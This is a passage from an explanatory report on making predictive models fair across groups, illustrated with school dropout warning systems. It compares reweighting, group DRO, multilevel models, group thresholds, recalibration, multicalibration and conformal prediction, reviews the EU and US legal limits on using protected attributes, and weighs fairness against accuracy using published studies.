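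Hill and colleagues used four data sets: Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour in celebrity photographs), CivilComments (whether an online comment is toxic) and MultiNLI (how two sentences are related). The table shows the smallest group in the standard version of each, and how closely the worst-group accuracies of ordinary training and retraining moved together when the researchers varied the balance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two accuracies always rose and fell together, though they might not be equal.

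| Data | Smallest group | Share of training data | Share of validation data | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 0.93 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.74 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention no demographic group | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.997 |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.80 |

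The evidence is strongest for CivilComments and Waterbirds. On CelebA, the individual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.93.

The table also helps to explain why earlier studies found gains from retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, they had retrained it on validation images, in which half of the waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in training. When Hill and colleagues used held-out training images without balancing them, the gain disappeared. Without balancing, retraining did not clearly improve worst-group accuracy on any of the four data sets. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier studies had compared retraining with networks that oversampling had weakened, which left more room for improvement.

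Another version, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γ × p), where p is the probability the first model gave to the correct outcome and γ is a constant. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.1 counts about five times as much as one with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues argue that this works by balancing the groups indirectly, because examples with low p come disproportionately from small groups.

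Last-layer retraining is still useful because developers need to label and balance only a small part of the data. When Hill and colleagues balanced the outcomes in the held-out data, retraining could match the best ordinary network trained on balanced outcomes, even if it started from a worse network. On the MultiNLI dataset, however, where outcomes are already balanced, ordinary training had higher worst-group accuracy than every version of retraining in that comparison.

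### How the methods compare

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, an early comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, showed that balancing the data could come close to more complicated methods, suggesting that developers often don't need them. *Change is Hard*, the comparison on 12 data sets, followed in 2023. Delzer and Bender list it among several large comparisons with mixed results. Some of these found that ordinary training could match or beat the specialised methods.

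Kim and colleagues offer a recent comparison for the kind of data that schools have, which are tables and not images. They used five data sets: census incomes, bank marketing, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides. They also predicted income from census records within each of three American states. For each characteristic, such as sex, they combined it with the outcome to make four groups, found the lowest of the four accuracies, and averaged this figure over the characteristics:

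| Method | Groups used in training | Five data sets | Three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 44.7% | 63.7% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 47.2% | 62.3% |
| Group DRO | True | 71.8% | 78.0% |
| TabICL, ordinary use | None | 47.5% | 66.8% |
| TabICL with group-balanced examples | True | 72.0% | 76.1% |

TabICL is a large network pretrained on many tables. It predicts by comparing a new case with labelled examples, so developers can balance those examples without retraining it. Doing so worked about as well as group DRO, which fits the older finding about balancing. Without balanced examples, TabICL was only slightly better than the ordinary network, so a more advanced model doesn't solve the problem by itself.

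Just Train Twice did little better than ordinary training on the five data sets and slightly worse in the three states. Kim and colleagues took its results from another team's study, so differences in set-up may have affected the comparison.

The large gains from group DRO are in true positive or true negative rates, because each group contains only one outcome. The ordinary network's lowest figure, 28.5% for credit card defaults, probably means that it missed most of the defaulters in one group. Methods that give more weight to the rarer outcome will raise this figure, partly by flagging more people. That may be what a school wants from a warning system, but it doesn't mean that overall accuracy rose by 27 points.

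Results are less encouraging for image data with very small groups. Delzer and Bender ran nine tests on images of squares, faces, tissue samples and ovarian follicles. In eight of them, the smallest group had eight training images. Worst-group accuracy averaged 22% before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after group DRO. In one test, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

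Delzer and Bender had no spare images to hold out for last-layer retraining, so they reused training images, usually just 32, which put the method at a disadvantage. On the follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 examples, last-layer retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, more than any other method did.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, did best on average, at 63%. It alters an image so that the model's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too, and if it hasn't, the image is added to the training data. The "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods lacked. A school without someone who can judge the altered cases reliably could not expect the same result.

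Group DRO also can't give weight to a group that is missing from the training data. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) found that group DRO excelled on an image task where each class was paired with one background. On a harder version, with several unfamiliar backgrounds in the test images, only the paper's own method, which uses visual explanations of the network's predictions to guide training, exceeded both 80% average accuracy and 60% worst-group accuracy. In a school survey, group DRO can balance Monday and Friday but offers no guarantee for a day that nobody has surveyed.

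### When group labels are missing

Methods presented as working without group labels often still use some. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for the training data (Group DRO), only for the validation data (Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting), or not at all. *ProME* (2026) withholds the labels during training but uses them in the validation data to choose the final model. Using any of these four methods therefore requires knowing at least some pupils' groups.

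If there are no labels at all, developers can estimate the groups. A method called GEORGE does this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network and record its representation of each training example.
2. Sort the examples with the same outcome into clusters with similar representations.
3. Train a new network by group DRO, treating each cluster as a group.

In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy averaged 62.9% across the five data sets, compared with 44.7% for the ordinary network and 71.8% for group DRO using the true groups. In the three states, GEORGE reached 64.7%, barely better than ordinary training.

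Kim and colleagues developed a similar method for TabPFN, the pretrained network from the stunting study. TabPFN divides its attention among the labelled examples, and its predicted probability of an outcome is the total share given to examples with that outcome. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, when TabPFN made a prediction for a typical case from a small group, only 23% of its attention went to examples from that group. This share rose to 56% after they used group DRO on estimated clusters to adjust how TabPFN distributes its attention. They changed only 8,320 of the network's 53 million parameters.

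| TabPFN | Five data sets | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.9% | 66.8% |
| Adjusted with estimated groups | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Adjusted with true groups | 73.7% | 77.2% |

On the five data sets, the estimated groups worked almost as well as the true ones. However, the average for the three states includes a failure in Massachusetts, where adjusting with estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, while adjusting with true groups raised it to 79.3%. The clusters used as estimated groups probably did not match the groups that Kim and colleagues tested. They give the same explanation for a similar drop when they trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan.

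The number of clusters can matter too. On the five data sets, using eight clusters per outcome instead of two lowered the result from 72.6% to 61.4% for adjusted TabPFN, and from 63.8% to 44.5% for a version of GEORGE with fixed settings. Kim and colleagues chose the number by how clearly the clusters separated, which required no group labels.

For images, Delzer and Bender tried an automatic method that groups cases by which parts of the image the network relied on. In four of their nine tests, the resulting labels were too poor to use. The method worked least well with very small groups and with complicated shortcuts, such as a person's gender, which no single part of the image reveals.

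Without any group labels, developers can't tell whether their case resembles the five data sets or Massachusetts, so it is often better to label a few hundred cases. For example, a school that never entered the survey day in its database could look it up on the original forms for 400 pupils, including enough from each day and outcome. It could use half of these pupils to retrain the model's last layer or choose between models, and the other half to check whether accuracy had improved for the worst-served group.

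## Should each group have its own model, threshold or correction?

The methods in the previous section use group labels during training, but the finished model can make predictions without knowing anybody's group. Developers can also let the prediction itself depend on the group. For pupils in different schools, they have five main options:

| Design | How a pupil's school affects the prediction | Main weakness |
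|---|---|---|
| Leave the school out | Not at all | Errors at different schools can cancel out and go unnoticed |
| Give it to the model as an input | As far as the model learns to use it | Little to learn from at small schools, nothing at new ones |
| Train a separate model per school | Completely | Each model has few examples |
| Train a multilevel model | More at large schools than at small ones | Small, unusual schools look too ordinary |
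| Correct a finished model | Through a changed risk or cut-off | Needs spare cases from each school |

### Leaving the group out or adding it as an input

A model that ignores group membership can be right on average even though its predictions are too low for one group and too high for another. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a possible case among 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. A model using age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation predicted 41 deaths in hospital, the number that occurred. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, where there were 31, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where there were 10. The evidence is weak, because chance could explain either group's result alone and the difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.048).

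Adding the group as an input would remove this average error. In a logistic regression, this input raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome by the same amount for every member of the group. The regression needs further terms to learn that 15 absences mean something different at one school than at another. More flexible models can learn such differences without them if they have enough examples.

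Leaving the group out also makes it harder for a model to correct for records that mean different things in different groups, like the drug arrests discussed earlier. The model may still use the group, because other features can reveal it, as a chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex.

### A separate model for each group

Separate models are attractive when different features predict the outcome in each group. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* (Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test that used Spanish-language tweets to detect anorexia. The data came from 177 users with signs of the disorder, 127 of them women, and 326 users without. Words about biological processes and suicide risk mattered more for men, while age, emotions and personal concerns mattered more for women.

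Training a separate model for each gender widened the gap in missed cases by up to 500%. When one model served both genders, most types of model already missed about twice the share of cases among women as among men. Including men's data had improved the predictions for women, and training on women alone removed 219 of the 503 examples.

The size of the increase is uncertain. There were only 50 affected men, so missing one more changes their rate by 2 percentage points. An algorithm had also guessed each user's gender from names, profiles and pictures. It was about 84% accurate on a hand-labelled sample, so some people were probably assigned to the wrong model.

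Earlier clinical work supports the same conclusion. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022) predicted deaths in hospital and survival after cancer. Without correction, its hospital model missed 39% of all deaths and 50% of deaths among Black patients. Training only on an under-represented group's records gave worse results than the original model on almost every measure.

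Keeping everyone's records and adding extra copies of records from the group's members who had the rarer outcome worked better. For example, the original breast cancer model identified 62% of the Asian patients who died within five years. A model trained with extra copies of such patients' records identified 78%, while models trained with extra copies for Black or Hispanic patients instead identified only 55% and 58%. Across four tasks, the model trained with extra copies for a group identified the largest share of that group's rarer outcomes in 16 of 24 comparisons.

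Part of this gain comes from flagging more people. For patients under 30 in the breast cancer task, balanced accuracy fell because the enriched model wrongly predicted death for more survivors. Giving existing examples more weight worked about as well as copying them, so the method is a targeted form of the reweighting described earlier. The main lesson for schools is that a model specialised for one group should still learn from the others' data.

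### A multilevel model that shares strength between schools

A multilevel model learns the effects of absences, grades and other features from all pupils together, and gives each school its own starting level, or intercept. It estimates how far each school's level differs from the average as follows:

school's correction = [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × observed difference

The observed difference is how far the school's pupils score, on average, above or below what the shared part of the model predicts. n is the number of pupils, σ is the spread of individual pupils' scores around the predictions for their school, and τ is the spread of true levels between schools. The hierarchical estimates of accuracy use the same shrinkage, but here it changes the predictions.

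Suppose a model predicts test scores, with σ = 10 points and τ = 2 points. In two schools, one with 10 pupils and one with 200, pupils score 4 points above the shared prediction:

| | School of 10 | School of 200 | New school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | +4 | +4 | None yet |
| Weight | 10/35 = 0.29 | 200/225 = 0.89 | 0 |
| Correction | +1.1 | +3.6 | 0 |
| Typical error if developers use the observed difference | 3.2 points | 0.7 points | |
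| Typical error of the correction | 1.7 points | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

For a school it has never seen, the model predicts as if the school were average. That will typically be wrong by 2 points, so the prediction interval needs to be wider for such a school. If the model also uses facts about schools, such as local poverty, it starts from the average of similar schools instead. Once 25 of the new school's pupils have results, the school's own record gets half the weight.

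Leaving the school out of the model gives every school a weight of 0, and estimating each school's level separately gives every school a weight of 1. Neither weight is best for both schools in the table. But if the school of 10 really is 4 points above the rest, the model will still underestimate its pupils by 2.9 points on average.

For yes-or-no outcomes, software estimates the corrections on the log-odds scale. There is no simple formula for them on that scale, but the corrections for small schools still shrink more. Developers can also let a feature's effect vary by school, so a multilevel model could account for School B's pupils being at risk only above 20 absences.

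### Group-specific thresholds

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change who gets flagged. Hardt and colleagues showed how to achieve equalised odds with a finished model, using only its scores, the outcomes and each person's group.

In the school example from the discussion of crossing ROC curves, the model catches 55% of future dropouts in the North and 20% in the South when it wrongly flags 10% of the pupils who will stay. If developers only want equal true positive rates, they can lower the South's cut-off until the model catches 55% there too, but it will then wrongly flag 27.5% of the southern pupils who will stay.

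Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. If both schools must keep that rate at 10%, no cut-off can catch more than 20% of the South's dropouts, so the share caught in the North has to fall to match. Developers could lower the North's cut-off until the model flags two thirds of the dropouts and one third of the others, and then cancel 70% of those flags at random. The model would then flag 20% of dropouts and 10% of the others at both schools. This is called levelling down, because the North would lose almost two thirds of the dropouts it used to catch and the South would gain nothing. The curves cross where both schools have a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 33%, and at that point equalised odds doesn't make predictions worse for either school.

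In the clinical study from 2022, separate cut-offs made little difference for large groups and worsened results for small ones, such as patients under 30, probably because the best cut-off in a small validation sample was partly due to chance.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) extends this kind of correction to outcomes with more than two classes and to cases where the system can't use a person's recorded group. In its experiments, building fairness into training could give higher accuracy, but correcting a finished model usually got closer to equal treatment of the groups. Calibrating the model first often helped, though not consistently.

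### Recalibrating each group

If scores mean different things in different groups, as they did in Wisconsin's warning system, it makes more sense to repair the scores than to set different cut-offs. Logistic recalibration fits a simple correction to cases the model has not seen:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a corrects risks that are too high or too low overall, and the slope b corrects risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With b = 1 and a = 0.69, the odds double, so a risk of 20% becomes 33% and 50% becomes 67%. Developers can fit a and b separately for each group. If b is positive, recalibration keeps the pupils within a group in the same order, so it can't correct a poor ranking.

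*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) recalibrated four risk formulas for three populations: African migrants, middle-aged people in Soweto and people in northern Sweden. Recalibration removed the systematic errors in all three populations. Afterwards, predicted and observed risks differed on average by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points among the migrants and 0.5 to 2.3 in Sweden, depending on the formula.

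Sometimes a better correction applied to all groups is enough. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) found that logistic recalibration improved a New York hospital system's model overall and across patient subgroups, and that it generally worked better than adjusting only the intercept.

A separate correction is unreliable when the group has little data. In the stroke study, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths among Arab patients was 0.64, but with only ten deaths, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 1.19. A correction based on those patients could be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction. To limit such errors, developers can shrink small groups' corrections towards the overall one, as a multilevel model does.

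### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Recalibrating by gender and then by school can still leave errors where the two overlap. Suppose a model gives 400 pupils a 20% risk of dropping out:

| | Girls | Boys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 10 of 100 drop out | 30 of 100 | 20% |
| School D | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for girls, for boys and for each school, but it is wrong by 10 points for every pupil's combination of gender and school. **Multicalibration** requires calibration in all the groups on a list at once, including overlapping ones. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, define it by a condition that must hold approximately for every group and every predicted risk r:

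average of h(x) × (predicted risk − outcome), among cases with predicted risk r ≈ 0

Here h(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) uses the standard algorithm, which works like this:

1. List the groups and sort predictions into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. Find a group and range in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a tolerance, here 1 percentage point.
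3. Shift those predictions to remove the difference.
4. Repeat until no such case remains, ignoring any that contain fewer than 0.1% of patients.

In the example, the algorithm would change the four combinations to 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%. When predictions are off by d, shifting them by that amount lowers their mean squared error by d², here 0.01. Every step therefore reduces the error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) traces this result to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018. They showed that developers can multicalibrate any model without raising its expected squared error, although the new model will be more complicated than the original.

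That guarantee concerns the whole population, and a real correction works from a sample. It also uses up data that could have trained the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether this is worthwhile on five tables, two collections of text and two of images, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and measured the calibration error in the worst group, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the standard algorithm and a newer family of algorithms with isotonic regression, which recalibrates everyone together and ignores groups:

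| Data and model | Uncorrected | Standard multicalibration | Newer multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Medical survey, simple neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, language model | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
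| Product reviews, neural network | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in each group too, so multicalibration added little. It helped badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped almost as much. On the medical survey, the standard multicalibration algorithm gave the same result for all six kinds of model tested, which suggests that its best setting used all the data for the correction and none for the original model.

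Multicalibration was more useful for text and images, where there were more data. The standard algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six tests, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. The one partial exception among the tabular datasets was a set of mortgage records. Multicalibration lowered the worst group's error there by 0.03 to 0.07, but with a neural network it also lowered accuracy by about 2%.

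Meta has since started using a different method, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). It trains a set of decision trees to correct a model's prediction, using that prediction as an extra feature, and then repeats the process. Developers list the features that matter, such as age and country, and the trees find the groups. If the first round makes predictions on validation data worse, the method keeps the original model. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling, which applies the logistic recalibration above to everybody, on 24 of 27 models. It also improved overall calibration in 86% of more than 120 other models.

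These are overall results from a company with enormous amounts of data, so they don't show how much small groups gained. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse the same approach mathematically and find that it doesn't necessarily need fewer examples than the usual algorithms. Under the usual guarantees, halving the tolerated error takes about 16 times as many examples, and the best method known still takes about eight times as many. A single school rarely has that much data, so ordinary recalibration is a better first step.

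### Prediction sets in a survey with 12 groups

A model can also express uncertainty by predicting a set of answers that should include the true one 90% of the time. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested whether such sets are equally reliable for different groups. It used a Pew Research Center survey in which American adults rated, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative they expect AI's impact to be. The 4,591 respondents were grouped by race and education into 12 groups.

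The method, called conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Train a model on 40% of the respondents.
2. For another 30%, score how poorly the true answer fits the model's predicted probabilities, and find the threshold that about 90% of the scores stay below.
3. For each remaining respondent, predict the set of all answers whose scores are below that threshold.

If the new respondents resemble those in the second step, this guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, whatever the model. But it promises nothing for any one group. The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Rafe and Das also tried a compromise, in which a group's own threshold gets a weight of n/(n + 50) and the common threshold gets the rest. This has the same form as the weight in the multilevel model, which was n/(n + 25) in the example above. They repeated everything on 100 random splits of the data,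 and their most accurate model gave these results:

| | One threshold | Group thresholds | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Average gap between best and worst group in a single split | 13.5 points | 14.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Gap between the groups' average coverages over all splits | 5.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Lowest average coverage of any group | 86.7% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
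| Answers per set | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.25 |

Rafe and Das focus on the gap within each split and conclude that group-specific calibration is not a dependable remedy. However, much of that gap is probably chance, because the smallest groups had only about 30 to 50 test respondents. With groups of these sizes, a gap of roughly 12 points would be normal even if every group's true coverage were 90%. Averaging each group's coverage over the splits removes most of this noise, and separate thresholds did narrow the gap between these averages and raise the worst group's coverage.

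Their warning still matters for anyone who calibrates a model once, on one sample. When the threshold for Black college graduates was set on about 45 respondents, their average coverage rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, overshooting the target, and their sets grew by 0.44 answers. The compromise raised their coverage to 89.5% with a much smaller increase in set size, so it is the safer choice for small groups, although it no longer has a mathematical guarantee.

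Using the survey's weights to set group thresholds widened the gap to 17.7 points. The scoring formula may also contribute to the differences between groups. It nearly always includes the most negative answer and then adds more positive ones, so the sets mainly miss people who are more optimistic than the model predicted.

### Arguments for and against using protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which anti-discrimination law restricts unequal treatment. The case for using one is strongest when the same record means different things in different groups, as with the drug arrests. Developers who ignore the attribute then leave in an error they know how to correct, and the people it harms may be those the law is meant to protect.

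The main objection is that two pupils whose records differ only in race or sex would get different predictions. Even if this makes predictions more accurate on average, a pupil can reasonably object to a higher risk score based on what other members of the group did. Families may also be unwilling to give a school sensitive information, and the labels may be wrong, as they were for some users in the anorexia study.

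Whether to treat groups separately depends largely on whether the recorded outcome is accurate. If a school expels Black pupils for conduct it tolerates in others, a model given pupils' race will learn this bias more precisely, and staff may treat its predictions as evidence about the pupils. It also depends on how the prediction is used. A higher score is easier to justify when it brings a pupil tutoring than when it keeps the pupil out of an advanced class.

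A protected attribute often stands in for something that developers could measure directly. If girls at one school leave because they look after younger siblings, a question about caring duties would identify those girls and any boys in the same position. Where no such measure exists, developers can use the attribute to test the model and guide its training but leave it out of the model's inputs. This avoids treating otherwise identical pupils differently, though it can't correct errors when the correction requires knowing a pupil's group.

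### What EU and US law allow

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes several educational uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding on admissions and evaluating learning outcomes. Whether a dropout warning system falls under these rules depends on its purpose. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

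This permission covers finding and correcting bias, but it doesn't exempt anyone who uses the predictions from anti-discrimination law. Gender is not among the especially sensitive categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so developers need to check which version is in force.

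American law varies by field and is clearest about thresholds in employment. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, Regulation B generally bars creditors from using race or sex to assess applicants.

In schools that receive federal funding, Title VI prohibits racial discrimination and Title IX prohibits sex discrimination. Public schools must also satisfy the Constitution's equal protection clause, under which courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A school that set a different warning-system cut-off for each race would run a serious legal risk, although that decision did not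 concern warning systems. Neither Title VI nor Title IX forbids schools from comparing a model's accuracy between groups.

School, grade and survey day are not protected attributes in either system, so developers are much freer to use multilevel models and corrections for them. But where schools are racially segregated, a correction for a school can have almost the same effect as one for race.

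## Does narrowing the gap cost accuracy, and does the gain last in new settings?

Suppose a model is 90% accurate in School A and 70% accurate in School B. Each of these changes would halve the gap:

| | School A | School B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Improvement at no cost | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Trade | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Levelling down | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

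When developers publish only the gap, readers can't tell which of these changes has happened. School B's pupils benefit from the first two but not from levelling down.

### When to expect each outcome

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) plots each model's accuracy for the best-served group against its accuracy for the worst-served group. The models on the outer edge form the Pareto frontier, where one group can do better only if the other does worse. Developers who start on the frontier can only trade one group's accuracy for the other's or level down, which lowers accuracy without helping either group, but those who start inside it can improve the model for both.

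A model is inside the frontier if it fits the data badly, for example because it relies on a shortcut. Better training can then help one group without hurting the other. New information, such as a more relevant feature, moves the frontier outwards.

Improving accuracy for one group typically lowers it for another when a single rule has to serve groups that need different ones, as with the two schools that needed different absence cut-offs. A model that knows each pupil's school and uses it well avoids this trade-off. Any remaining gap in accuracy exists because outcomes are harder to predict in one school, and closing it without new information means making predictions for the other school less accurate.

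A programme with a fixed number of places also creates a trade-off between groups, because each place given to a pupil in one group leaves one fewer for the other.

### Small costs in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes of this kind:

| Programme | Predicted outcome | Groups compared |
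|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Kansas | Return to jail within a year | White people and others |
| Housing inspections in San José | Serious safety violation | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention in El Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | Pupils much older than their classmates and others |
| Crowdfunding for American classrooms | Request misses its funding goal | Poorer and richer schools |

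Each programme could help only a limited number of people or projects, such as the 10,000 pupils at highest risk out of about 300,000 in the state of San Salvador. The original models found a much larger share of the cases in some groups than in others. In Kansas, this share, called the true positive rate, was about 50% higher for White people than for others.

Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own cut-off to equalise true positive rates without changing the total number selected. They set the cut-offs on earlier cases and tested them on later ones. The gaps shrank substantially, while the share of selected cases that had the outcome changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

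Narrowing the gap can reduce accuracy only slightly because the people added to a list may have nearly the same risk as those they replace. Suppose a ministry selects 200 pupils, 100 of whom would drop out, with 60 of those in towns and 40 in the countryside. Both areas have the same number of future dropouts overall. If the ministry replaces the 25 lowest-ranked town pupils, who have a 42% risk, with 25 rural pupils who just missed the cut-off and have a 38% risk, the list will include an average of 49.5 future dropouts from each area, or 99 in total instead of 100.

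Overall accuracy hardly changes, but there is still a trade-off, because about ten future dropouts in towns lose their places in the programme. In this research, "no trade-off" means only that the programme as a whole does no worse.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss of accuracy in two situations. If a programme can help a large share of people, it is already selecting from a range of scores where actual cases are sparse, so equalising the rates may take many more swaps. The loss may also be larger if the features are much less predictive for one group than for another. Separate cut-offs by race also carry the legal risk described in the previous section.

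### How fairness methods can make a model worse for everyone

Zietlow and colleagues found less favourable results in image recognition. They compared accuracy for men and women on photographs of celebrities, and every existing fairness method they tested lowered accuracy for both groups, including the group that had lower accuracy to begin with.

One explanation for a penalty's limited effect is that there is hardly any gap between groups on the training images for it to correct. Weights can lose their effect in large networks for a similar reason. The gap on new images comes mainly from variance, and a method can still shrink it by damaging the model, since random guessing gives every group the same error rate.

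Their own method checks which group is doing worst on held-out images and creates extra training images for it by blending similar photographs. These are averages over 32 tasks, such as detecting glasses:

| Groups | Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 10,000 | 85.7% → 85.9% | 89.4% → 89.6% | 23 → 25 points |
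| Men and women, split by correct answer | 10,000 | 62.2% → 64.4% | 85.7% → 84.9% | 19 → 13 points |
| Men and women, split by correct answer | 160,000 | 61.7% → 68.1% | 87.4% → 85.8% | 22 → 12 points |

In the first row, worst-group and overall accuracy both rose slightly, but the gap in true positive rates widened. A developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the better model. The other two rows show a trade-off. When groups are split by the correct answer, the model usually has to give the worst group's answer more often to improve its accuracy on that group, which causes mistakes in other groups.

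Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error in the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why levelling down can happen even when a method works as intended. Suppose that a model finds 80% of lung cancers in White patients and 60% in Black patients, with 1,000 cancers in each group. Developers could change the results in two ways:

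- **Require equal rates.** The model finds 70% in both groups. It catches 100 more cancers in Black patients and misses 100 more in White patients.
- **Require at least 80% for everyone.** The model catches 200 more cancers in Black patients and misses no more in White patients, but sends more healthy people for further tests.

Software that maximises accuracy while enforcing equality tends towards the first solution, because changing the predictions the model is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that it improved results for one group and worsened them for the other.

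They call the second group's loss levelling down because it did not cause the first group's gain. This is convincing for cancer screening if the hospital can afford more follow-up tests. It is less convincing for a school with 50 tutoring places, where helping more pupils in one group means helping fewer in another. Schools should therefore check whether the number of pupils they can flag is fixed before accepting a loss for any group. If it isn't, a minimum true positive rate for every group is the better target.

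### What newer studies add

*New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (Yesil Science, August 2026) presents a training method as evidence that medical AI can become fairer without becoming less accurate. The method, from Zhang, Dunn and colleagues' *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (2025), adds a penalty during training if the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis is systematically higher for some groups than for others. The model doesn't need information about a patient's group to make a prediction.

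On photographs of skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. The largest difference in true positive rates between six groups fell from 50 to 26 points. The numbers of missed cancers were:

| Patients | Cancers | Missed after ordinary training | Missed with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
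| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |
| All | 379 | 64 | 46 |

The model missed fewer cancers in every group, so narrowing the gap did not make detection worse for any of them. But the size of the reduction is doubtful, because these counts imply a gap of 28 points before and 20 after, not 50 and 26. The reported p-value is below 0.0001, but it seems to have been calculated as if the gap were a share of all 2,004 test images, when the gap depends on groups with as few as eight cancers.

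The new method may not be necessary, since ordinary reweighting also reached an AUC of 0.97, with a gap of 28 points. Group DRO had a lower AUC than ordinary training for women up to 40 (0.83 compared with 0.84).

For glaucoma, an eye disease, the new method reduced the gap from 41 to 31 points while the AUC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72. An older fairness method, which targeted age, sex and race in turn, widened the gap to 66 points and lowered the AUC to 0.67.

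Other recent results are also mixed:

- Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-MoE*, report better accuracy and smaller gaps together on the same glaucoma data.
- *Fair-Eye Net* (2026), another glaucoma system, narrowed its gap in missed diagnoses mainly by adjusting cut-offs and calibration, not by giving up overall performance.
- *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) cut the difference in true positive rates between age groups from 10.8 to 0.9 points on skin images. On eye scans, the same method widened the difference in false positive rates between men and women from 2.2 to 4.8 points.

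New methods usually look best in the papers that introduce them. The review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* describes an independent comparison of ten methods on nine medical data sets, in which none was significantly better than ordinary training.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

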